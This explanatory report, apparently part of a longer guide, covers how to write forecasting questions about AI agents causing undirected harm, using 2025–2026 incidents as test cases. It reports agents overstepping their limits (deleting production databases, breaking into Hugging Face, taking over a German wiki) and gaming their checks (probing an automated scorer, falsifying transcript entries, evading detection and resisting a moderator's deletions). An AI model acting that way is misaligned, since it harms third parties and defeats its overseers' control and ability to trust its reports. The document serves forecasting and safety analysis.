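According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, crime by an autonomous AI, or loss of control. Gomez and colleagues note that the deception trigger is the only one that doesn't require confirmed harm. An agent that deleted $10 million of customers' data would probably not trigger a report.

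Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. These reports would be very useful to a resolver, but California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor will see them, possibly with trade secrets blacked out. The public will get an annual summary, the first due on 1 January 2027 according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because the statute calls for anonymised and aggregated information, a resolver may still be unable to match an entry in the summary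 to an event.

In the EU, the EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
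- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition has no dollar threshold, so a $10 million loss could qualify. But the duty probably binds almost nobody so far. Although Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by those dates will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, and an ordinary coding agent may never count as high-risk.

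Article 55 of the Act matters more for agents. It requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and National Law Review confirms that the EU did not postpone this duty. Lawyers disagree about its scope. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion but that future incidents may fall outside the Act. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that OpenAI was obliged to file its report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so a report wouldn't prove much about fault.

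The Act doesn't require anyone to publish these reports. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office must publish any decision that an AI system's provider broke the rules and any commitment that the Office makes binding, with the names of the parties. Such a decision would be an excellent but slow resolution source. By late November 2026, the Commission had got as far as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

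Gomez and colleagues also show how moderate harm can fall outside the definitions. They built an eight-part test to decide which incidents need an international response and tried it on ten cases. An exposed database on an agent platform and a misaligned autonomous agent both fell short of the top level, but a case of data poisoning involving several agents reached it. They say SB 53 would miss a breach that affects 10,000 users and does real psychological harm but injures fewer than 50 people and costs less than $1 billion. By contrast, the EU's rules for financial companies include a threshold of €100,000 for computer incidents. An agent's $10 million mistake at a bank might therefore reach a regulator sooner than the same mistake at an AI laboratory.

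For a question about 2027, the reporting laws can't be the only source. The criteria should accept a published finding if one appears, but not require one.

### A deadline for the event and a deadline for the evidence

The RAND question required all three conditions, including attribution, to be met before it closed and resolved on 1 July 2026. An attack on 28 June would have left about two days to formally attribute it to a state, which can take months.

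A question should set two deadlines, one for the event and a later one for public evidence of it. The time between them is a grace period. If every incident took exactly 90 days to confirm and the only deadline were 31 December, an event after 2 October couldn't count, so a question meant to cover a year would cover only nine months.

Real confirmation lags vary. If events are equally likely on every day of a period of $W$ days, the average lag is $m$ days and the grace period is $G$ days, a simple model (with exponentially distributed lags) gives the share of events confirmed in time as

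$$1 - \frac{m}{W}\left(e^{-G/m} - e^{-(W+G)/m}\right)$$

If proof arrives an average of 90 days after an incident, 76% of incidents during a one-year question are proven in time without a grace period, and 97% with a grace period of six months. If the average lag is 180 days, the shares fall to 57% and 84%. These estimates are too optimistic because they assume that every incident is eventually proven, and some victims will never disclose their losses.

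Grace periods matter less for long questions. Manifold's question on restricted systems requires documentation by 31 December 2045 and otherwise resolves No the next day, but a documentation lag of a few months is tiny compared with 20 years. Grace periods also make forecasters wait longer for their scores. It is best to stop taking forecasts at the event deadline, because after that people would be predicting whether proof will surface, which is a different skill from predicting what agents will do.

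### How often questions fail

Even carefully written questions sometimes can't be answered. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, measured how often this happens when AI agents write the questions. Their system drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other AI agents then rated each one on quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could resolve it, and the system kept only questions with the top rating on all three. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

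An expert forecaster checked a random 100 of the generated questions and found that 3 needed annulment. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate a rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. They put Metaculus's historical rate at about 8%. Their system may well be better, but the Metaculus figure is still just inside the interval, and the two sets of questions cover different subjects. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the generated questions judged 12 (8.1%) ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

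The three questions were annulled because data were missing, not because their definitions were vague. A US government shutdown stopped one data series, and for the other two questions the permitted sources had never published the required figures. A question that relied on SB 53 reports would fail for the same reason.

The automated resolver gave the wrong result on 4 of the 100 questions, including two that it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues found that one of their models, Gemini 3 Pro, tended to rely on snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. It was also hard to prove that something hadn't happened. A US attack on Greenland would have been widely reported, so a lack of reports would be good evidence for No. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that the US Treasury didn't add five names to a sanctions list. A private company's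 $10 million loss could also get little coverage, so a question about such losses should define No as the absence of acceptable evidence by the deadline.

Questions about AI agents probably fail more than 4% of the time. Many of the questions in the study concerned official decisions, court cases or published statistics, and all covered less than three months.

### A model question for 2027

The following question applies these lessons at the $10 million threshold.

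*Will an AI agent, with no person directing the harmful act, cause at least $10 million of documented third-party loss in an event during 2027?*

The question resolves Yes if acceptable evidence, published by 30 June 2028, makes it more likely than not that a single event met all the conditions below. Otherwise, it resolves No on 1 July 2028, and later discoveries don't change the answer. Forecasting closes on 31 December 2027.

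- An AI agent is an AI system, built on a large language model or similar general-purpose model, that takes a series of actions through tools or software to reach a goal, without approval of each step. Driver assistance, conventional trading algorithms and chatbots that can only talk don't count.
- No person asked for the harmful act, or for that kind of harm to any real victim. Broad goals such as "cut our cloud bill" don't count as direction. Neither do instructions to attack a target that the person owned or believed to be fictional, if the agent harmed someone else instead. An act that a person specifically reviewed and approved doesn't qualify. Poor supervision and excessive permissions don't rule an event out.
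- A third party is anyone except the developer of the model or agent, the person or organisation running the agent, and their owners and affiliates.
- Loss means unrecovered money or property, the cost of investigating the event and restoring data and systems, and profit lost during an outage. The loss must be one that would not have occurred without the agent's act. Insurance payments don't reduce it. Falls in share prices, reputational harm, fines, security upgrades and dollar values for deaths or injuries don't count.
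- An event is a harmful act, or a connected series of acts, by one agent or by several agents working on the same task. It must begin between 1 January and 31 December 2027, in Coordinated Universal Time. Losses to different victims add up, but unconnected failures at different organisations do not, even if they involve the same model.
- Acceptable evidence about the agent's role and the lack of human direction is a finding by a court, regulator or other government body, an admission by the agent's developer or operator, or a report by an outside investigator who examined the logs.
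- Acceptable evidence about the amount is any of those, or a securities filing, audited accounts, an insurer's statement of claims paid or a sworn court document. A news report counts only if it quotes or describes evidence of these kinds. Database entries, social media posts and a victim's unsupported estimate don't count.

Some of these choices are debatable. The third-party condition excludes losses to the company running the agent, even ruinous ones, so in a case like PocketOS only the customers' losses would count. The condition is there because outsiders can rarely check a loss that a company inflicted on itself, and because harm to others matters more to regulators. Another writer might classify an evaluation that spills over into a real company as misuse, since a person ordered an attack. Either rule can work if forecasters know it in advance.

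"More likely than not" is a lenient standard for a first event, but the lists of acceptable evidence should exclude most weak claims before the resolver weighs them. The lists will also exclude some real losses. A private company that loses $12 million because of a supplier's AI agent may settle quietly and never publish a figure, and the question would resolve No unless another event qualified. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that such a loss occurs, then lower that estimate to account for the chance that nobody documents the loss in time.

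## Testing a question on the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Careful readers can disagree about how to apply criteria that seem precise to the person who wrote them. The easiest way to find out whether they do is to test a draft on past incidents before anyone forecasts the question.

### How the test works

The writer picks six to eight known incidents and gives two readers the same documents about them. The readers work separately and treat each incident as if it had happened within the question's dates. They mark every condition as met, not met or unclear, and then give a verdict. Neither reader should be the writer, who already knows what the words were supposed to mean.

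The marks for individual conditions matter because two readers can both answer No for different reasons. If one rejects an incident because a person directed it and the other because the loss was too small, they will disagree about a similar incident that causes a large enough loss.

It is also easy to overestimate how well the readers agree. Suppose each of them answers Yes for two incidents out of eight, and their verdicts match on six. That is 75% agreement, but two people who handed out their Yes answers at random would match 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

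$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the example, kappa is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.33. Eight incidents are too few for a reliable estimate, so the writer will learn more from finding which clause caused each disagreement.

Two readers would disagree about an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. The Decoder reports that four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blames user error. It says that someone had misconfigured the access controls, that the same problem could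 have occurred with any developer tool or manual action, and that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss them.

The two accounts can both be true, because engineers can grant an agent too much access and the agent can then use it to delete something nobody asked it to delete. Readers who look for what made the harm possible will blame the access controls and answer No, while those who look for what selected the harmful act will answer Yes. They would probably agree if one sentence in the criteria stated whether excessive permissions disqualify an event.

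### Losses for the people running the agent

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people program by describing what they want. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database. It held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. The agent told him it couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack points out that he seems to have believed it, although Replit's documentation described a way to restore an earlier version. Replit recovered the data, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, so the lasting loss was probably small.

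A case from China also stayed within the organisation that ran the agent. An agent called ROME began mining cryptocurrency without instruction while a research team affiliated with the technology company Alibaba was training it, as Axios reported on 7 March in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The agent diverted computing power from its own training. It also opened hidden network connections, and the researchers at first suspected an ordinary security breach, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* objects to calling this a conscious decision, because the behaviour was a side effect of training that rewarded the agent for success. That is a fair point about the agent's mind, but a forecaster only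 needs to know that no person directed the mining. The only witnesses are the developers, who also owned the diverted computing power.

The only case with a reported dollar cost happened at an unnamed financial company. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, cites a report by Google Cloud and its security business Mandiant. The company had given an agent access to its billing databases to correct anomalies in the accounts. The agent kept trying and failing to fix a corrupted entry. In less than an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid requests, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. Churchill writes for a company that works on AI agents, and his account is third-hand, so a resolver would need to check the original report.

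### Harm to outsiders

The espionage campaign that Anthropic described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) was misuse, because people set the goals. A Chinese state-sponsored group told Claude that it was helping a cybersecurity firm with defensive tests, then used it against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

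In February 2026, it was much harder to tell whether a person was in charge. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library Matplotlib, rejected a small code change from an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of "gatekeeping". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated and took the reply as a sign of how autonomous the agent was. 404 Media was more sceptical, calling the account an "alleged AI agent" and noting that humans had often posed as AI on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The blog post was public, but readers couldn't tell from it whether a person had asked for it. The news site Ars Technica withdrew an article on the episode because it contained quotes fabricated by AI, so it is risky for a question's criteria to accept a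 single credible media report.

The PocketOS deletion on 24 April 2026 did more practical damage because car rental companies rely on PocketOS for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some customers "literally cannot operate" without it. The agent took about nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, both Crane and the cloud provider, Railway, say the data has since been restored. Railway's statement is valuable because Crane also blames Railway, so the two companies had little reason to protect each other.

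Between May and the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, and used it as a message board. Seetharaman and Satter's *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits and exchanged advice on cheating at tasks and avoiding detection. About 13,000 of the edits came in a single week in June, according to Willison's timeline. When a moderator began deleting pages, the agents made backup copies. Outside researchers discovered the activity in late August. They linked the agents to OpenAI through account names, server logs and later visits to the site by OpenAI employees. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after the researchers published their findings, and admitted that it had not disclosed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment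 disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site was unavailable when SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* appeared, but that doesn't prove the agents had brought it down.

In July 2026, agents also targeted real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm. GitHub, which hosts the project,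 confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service.

### Eight cases against four criteria

The table gives one reading of these eight cases. "No human direction" and "third party" mean the same as in the model question for 2027, but here actual harm of any kind or size counts as damage.

| Case | AI agent | No human direction | Third-party damage | Confirmed by someone other than the victim |
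|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by Replit |
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by Anthropic |
| Attack on a maintainer, February 2026 | Probably | Unclear | Reputation only | The post, but not who was behind it |
| ROME, reported March 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Railway |
| German wiki, from May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by outside researchers and OpenAI |
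| AISI test, July 2026 | Yes | Arguable | No | Yes, by AISI and GitHub |
| Accounting agent, reported September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably, by Google Cloud and Mandiant |

Only the PocketOS and German wiki incidents meet all four criteria without qualification. Neither involved an injury or has a published dollar loss.

The AISI entry is "arguable" because AISI asked the agents to attack, though only a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. Under a rule that compares the instruction with the harmful act, deceiving a maintainer whom nobody had mentioned was still the agents' own choice. A reader who thinks that anyone who orders an attack accepts the consequences would mark the entry No.

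The last column combines several facts. A cloud provider can confirm that someone used a valid token to delete a volume, but it can't tell from its records whether the agent or a person decided to delete it. That evidence would be in the agent's logs. A question writer who asks for confirmation should specify whether it has to cover the harm, the agent's role, or the fact that nobody told the agent to do it.

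### Which case came first

The order of events depends on the criterion. The next table adds the AWS outage and the January 2026 case from Anthropic's evaluations, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

| What the question requires | First of these cases to qualify |
|---|---|
| A destructive act by an agent that nobody asked for | Replit, July 2025 |
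| Harm to a third party, even if a person directed the agent | Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 |
| Undirected disruption of a service that third parties use | AWS, December 2025, or PocketOS, April 2026, for a reader who accepts Amazon's explanation |
| An undirected break-in at a third party | Anthropic's evaluation, January 2026 |
| Undirected harm to a person's reputation | Attack on the maintainer, February 2026, if no person ordered it |
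| Undirected harm to a third party, uncovered by outside investigators | German wiki, from May 2026 |
| Undirected harm with a published price | Accounting agent, reported September 2026 |

Depending on the criterion, the date ranges from July 2025 to September 2026. For a forecaster who had predicted early 2026, the choice of criterion would matter more than any evidence about what agents can do.

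Organisations that announce a "first" usually choose a narrow category. Anthropic called its espionage case the first reported campaign of its kind, and a report quoted by CyberScoop describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. Both claims can be true because people directed the agents in the espionage campaign.

A mistake in an incident record can also change the order of cases. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives May 2023 as the start of the wiki incident, three years too early. A resolver who copied that date would have made the incident the earliest case in the table by more than two years. The entry's summary is AI-generated, as is the one in OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). The ROME entry's explanation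 for its label refers to a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot. Both entries are useful for finding news stories, but a resolver should take the facts from the stories.

More cases are likely to surface. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that by 26 September 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents had gone too far on their websites. Four of them were Australian government bodies. Some of this activity may have come before the wiki incident. Few of the organisations have described what happened.

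### Permissions and misread instructions

In several of these cases, people had given the agents more access than they needed. The AI Incident Database describes the PocketOS token as "broadly scoped", and Amazon admits to a misconfigured role. If excessive permissions disqualified an event, neither case would count, and a question about autonomous harm would mostly cover agents that break through security barriers. That question would suit a security researcher, but an insurer would want to include the deletions.

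Misread instructions cause more disagreement, because people describe the same act in different ways. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to an agent "misinterpreting a routine task". In an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Crane says the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". Only the OECD's version might lead a reader to think that unclear instructions were partly to blame.

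Anthropic's evaluations show why criteria shouldn't depend on what an agent believed. The prompts falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so in July 2026 Anthropic called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

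A resolver who relied on the July explanation could have classified these cases as honest mistakes and then had to reconsider after the reassessment. The prompts are better evidence because their wording doesn't change when researchers learn more about the model. None of the prompts asked Claude to attack a real company.

### Victims, operators and missing prices

Some cases never become public because the victim and the operator are the same organisation. The ROME paper reports one such case, but another company could have fixed the problem and said nothing. The public record of these cases therefore depends on how willing companies are to disclose embarrassing incidents.

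The operator's costs can also be much larger than the victims'. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' activity. At that rate, the bill reaches $10 million in 20 days, and OpenAI had said that the review could take months (IANS, *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents*, 2026). A question that counted investigation costs without a third-party condition or a single-event rule could resolve Yes because a developer investigated thoroughly. Including both conditions would exclude all of this spending.

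Rough arithmetic can show whether a case without a dollar figure is near a threshold. PocketOS's customers would have had to lose more than $330,000 an hour for losses to reach $10 million in 30 hours, which is hard to believe of a small software company's clients. Reversing 15,000 edits on the German wiki would cost $12,500 if each took one minute and the person doing it was paid $50 an hour. The $50,000 accounting bill is 0.5% of $10 million.

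Because these figures are low, two readers applying the $10 million question from the previous section could reject all eight cases on the amount alone and never discover any other disagreement. The writer should run the test again, telling readers to assume that each incident caused a documented loss of $20 million. PocketOS and the German wiki would then probably qualify, provided that the loss fell on third parties. Replit and ROME would fail because the losses belonged to the people running the agents, and the espionage campaign would fail because people directed it. Readers would be most likely to disagree about the accounting agent, since Churchill's account doesn't specify whose transactions the agent disrupted.

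## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: how it was attributed and which questions it answers

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers behind it. This is probably the best-documented attack by agents so far, but the evidence came out over four months, so careful resolvers would have reached different answers depending on the date.

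### 16 July: an unidentified attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous system of agents carried out from start to finish. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events but didn't know which LLM the agents used. It thought the attacker might have used a jailbroken commercial model or an open model without safeguards. The company had reported the incident to law enforcement and was still checking whether the agents had touched customers' data.

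A resolver could already have answered Yes to a question about unauthorised access by an AI, because Hugging Face had the logs. The company might still have had a reason to blame AI, since a sophisticated AI attacker could be less embarrassing to an AI company than an ordinary break-in. A question about autonomous harm had to stay open. A resolver forced to choose between autonomous action and misuse would have picked misuse, because both of Hugging Face's guesses suggested that a person had directed the agents to attack it.

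OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes what followed. On 19 July, a security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for credentials to be revoked.

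The evidence for this attribution is unusually good because two companies gathered it separately and it matched. Getting it also depended on luck, since according to OpenAI, the activity that set off the alert was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. Without that alert, the intrusion might still be on record as the work of an unknown hacker. Some attacks now recorded as misuse may likewise be autonomous harm by agents whose operators never noticed.

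### 21 July: OpenAI names its own models

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. A resolver could now conclude that agents under test had broken into another company and that nobody had told them to. The identification was solid because OpenAI had made the admission against its own interest and Hugging Face agreed with it. The claim that nobody had told the agents to break in still depended on OpenAI's word.

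Early accounts made the attack sound like the work of one or two agents. Axios' headline was *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and OpenAI's post refers to both "an AI agent" and a combination of models. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a detailed timeline that Hugging Face published in late July, which also refers only to "the agent".

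The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), is a worse guide. It dates the intrusion to 22 July, nine days after the intrusion ended, and calls it "a direct misuse and malfunction of AI", although many forecasting questions treat misuse and malfunction as alternatives.

The list of victims also grew. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the agents had also got into material belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. When reporters asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether there might be more, he answered, "There could be, yeah" (Fortune, 2026). Any estimate of total losses made in July would therefore have been provisional.

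### 26 August: about 700 attackers

The size of the attack became clear only when outsiders saw the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on the unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

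These numbers show a flaw in the model question for 2027, which counts the acts of several agents as one event only if the agents are working on the same task. The agents in this attack worked together despite having many different ExploitGym tasks, so a strict resolver could split the intrusion into hundreds of events, each with a tiny share of the loss. The question should instead count the acts of any agents that coordinate with one another as one event.

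The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In July, Hugging Face believed the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attackers were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they had already found a way to produce the answers and expected the scorer to reject them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver. Resolvers don't have to decide which explanation is right, because no person wanted Hugging Face attacked in any of them.

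The investigation was independent but limited. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say they noted every important redaction. They did not examine how far the intruding agents had got into anyone's systems, or anything that happened after 13 July. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read roughly 1,300 transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them.

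A resolver could therefore accept the report as outside confirmation of the agents' role and instructions. The evidence of the damage still came from the two companies, although OpenAI had hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

The time to confirmation depended on the standard of proof. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The developer's admission came after 10 days and the outside investigators' report after 46. A question that required a court's finding would still be unresolved in December.

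### November: California's lawsuit

*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a September lawsuit that holds OpenAI "responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit has no merit. California filed its own suit on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

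The complaint contained no new findings that would help resolve a forecasting question, though the case could later bring out internal documents. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the intrusion one of "80 known incidents". A forecaster would want to see the list before using that number, since some of the incidents may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

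Bonta also says that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The attack could still count as autonomous harm, because a developer can foresee what an agent will do without instructing it to do so. But a ruling for California could matter for questions that exclude human negligence, as Metaculus' two questions about "AI malfunction" do. Under that wording, the incident is less likely to qualify if OpenAI's failure is better documented.

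### The confirmed damage

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account of what the agents did to Hugging Face:

- They ran commands on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one machine.
- They gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of computers.
- They took credentials for cloud services, code repositories and the company's internal messaging platform.
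- They downloaded four private code repositories.
- They copied some private data and placed part of it in public datasets, some of it encrypted.

Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets and apps on its site, or with the software packages it publishes. It says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, and that the only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. The agents changed one private code repository, but the change never reached the live service. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products.

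These negative findings depend on complete and accurate records. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach points out that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that nothing was taken. There is some reason for caution here, because Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The ones they noticed were small, easily spotted tests. Hugging Face also had its own platform logs, which makes a large undetected theft less likely.

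Neither company's published accounts give the cost of the response. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and these expenses would all count under the model question. The figure most often attached to the incident, $100 million, is the value of a request, not a loss. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* explains that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit computing power worth that much so that the site's users could build cyber defences. TechSpot notes that he asked for this and the agents' records instead of damages. Because Hugging Face isn't suing, it may never have to prove a loss.

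At an assumed $400 an hour, $10 million would pay for 25,000 hours of outside help, or about 12 people working full-time for a year. That seems like more help than an intrusion of less than five days would require, especially since Hugging Face says AI let it do in hours an analysis that usually takes days. Lost business could add to the total, but nobody has documented any. One published cost is the roughly $400,000 of computing credits that Wijk and colleagues used, but that is only 4% of the $10 million threshold, and the third-party condition would exclude it because OpenAI supplied the credits.

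### Did people direct the attack?

OpenAI had told its models to hack in a test that, according to its July post, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". It had also reduced their tendency to refuse and left out the filters that protect its public products. It had trained the unreleased model to be persistent and to work with other agents. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Someone who gives these facts the most weight will attribute the intrusion to people who ordered an attack and lost control of where it went.

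Schneier asks why the US government isn't charging OpenAI under its main computer crime law. He also asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and that he describes as another experiment that escaped the lab. The comparison is a fair challenge on liability, but the cases differ in human direction, because Robert Morris wrote his program to copy itself onto other people's computers.

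OpenAI's instructions were much narrower. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI told each agent to use one specific vulnerability in its target program and that any other approach would count as a failure. Nobody named Hugging Face as a target, and OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet. The agents' reasoning shows that at least some understood these limits. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." Another noticed that its task didn't cover an outside company and paused until another agent posted "GO" and gave it six minutes.

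The evidence that nobody directed the attack is stronger. The ExploitGym instructions allowed only one route, whereas those in the UK AI Security Institute's test were open to dispute. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) concluded in July that "no human directed the attack", and later evidence supports this. The missed warnings are evidence of carelessness, which is permitted under the model question.

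### Verdicts under the earlier wordings

Manifold's "rogue AI" market is harder to apply because it excludes AIs trained to escape from toy sandboxes, and a trader holding No shares could argue that OpenAI's hacking test is much the same. But the tasks asked the agents to attack a program inside the sandbox, not to leave it, and nobody had given hundreds of agents the goal of working together to deceive a scorer. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI judged the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

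The phrase "not trained to cause harm" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether the training must be deliberate. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, and that training had unintentionally rewarded it. If accidental rewards count, almost any misbehaving model would fail the condition, so it makes more sense to count only deliberate training.

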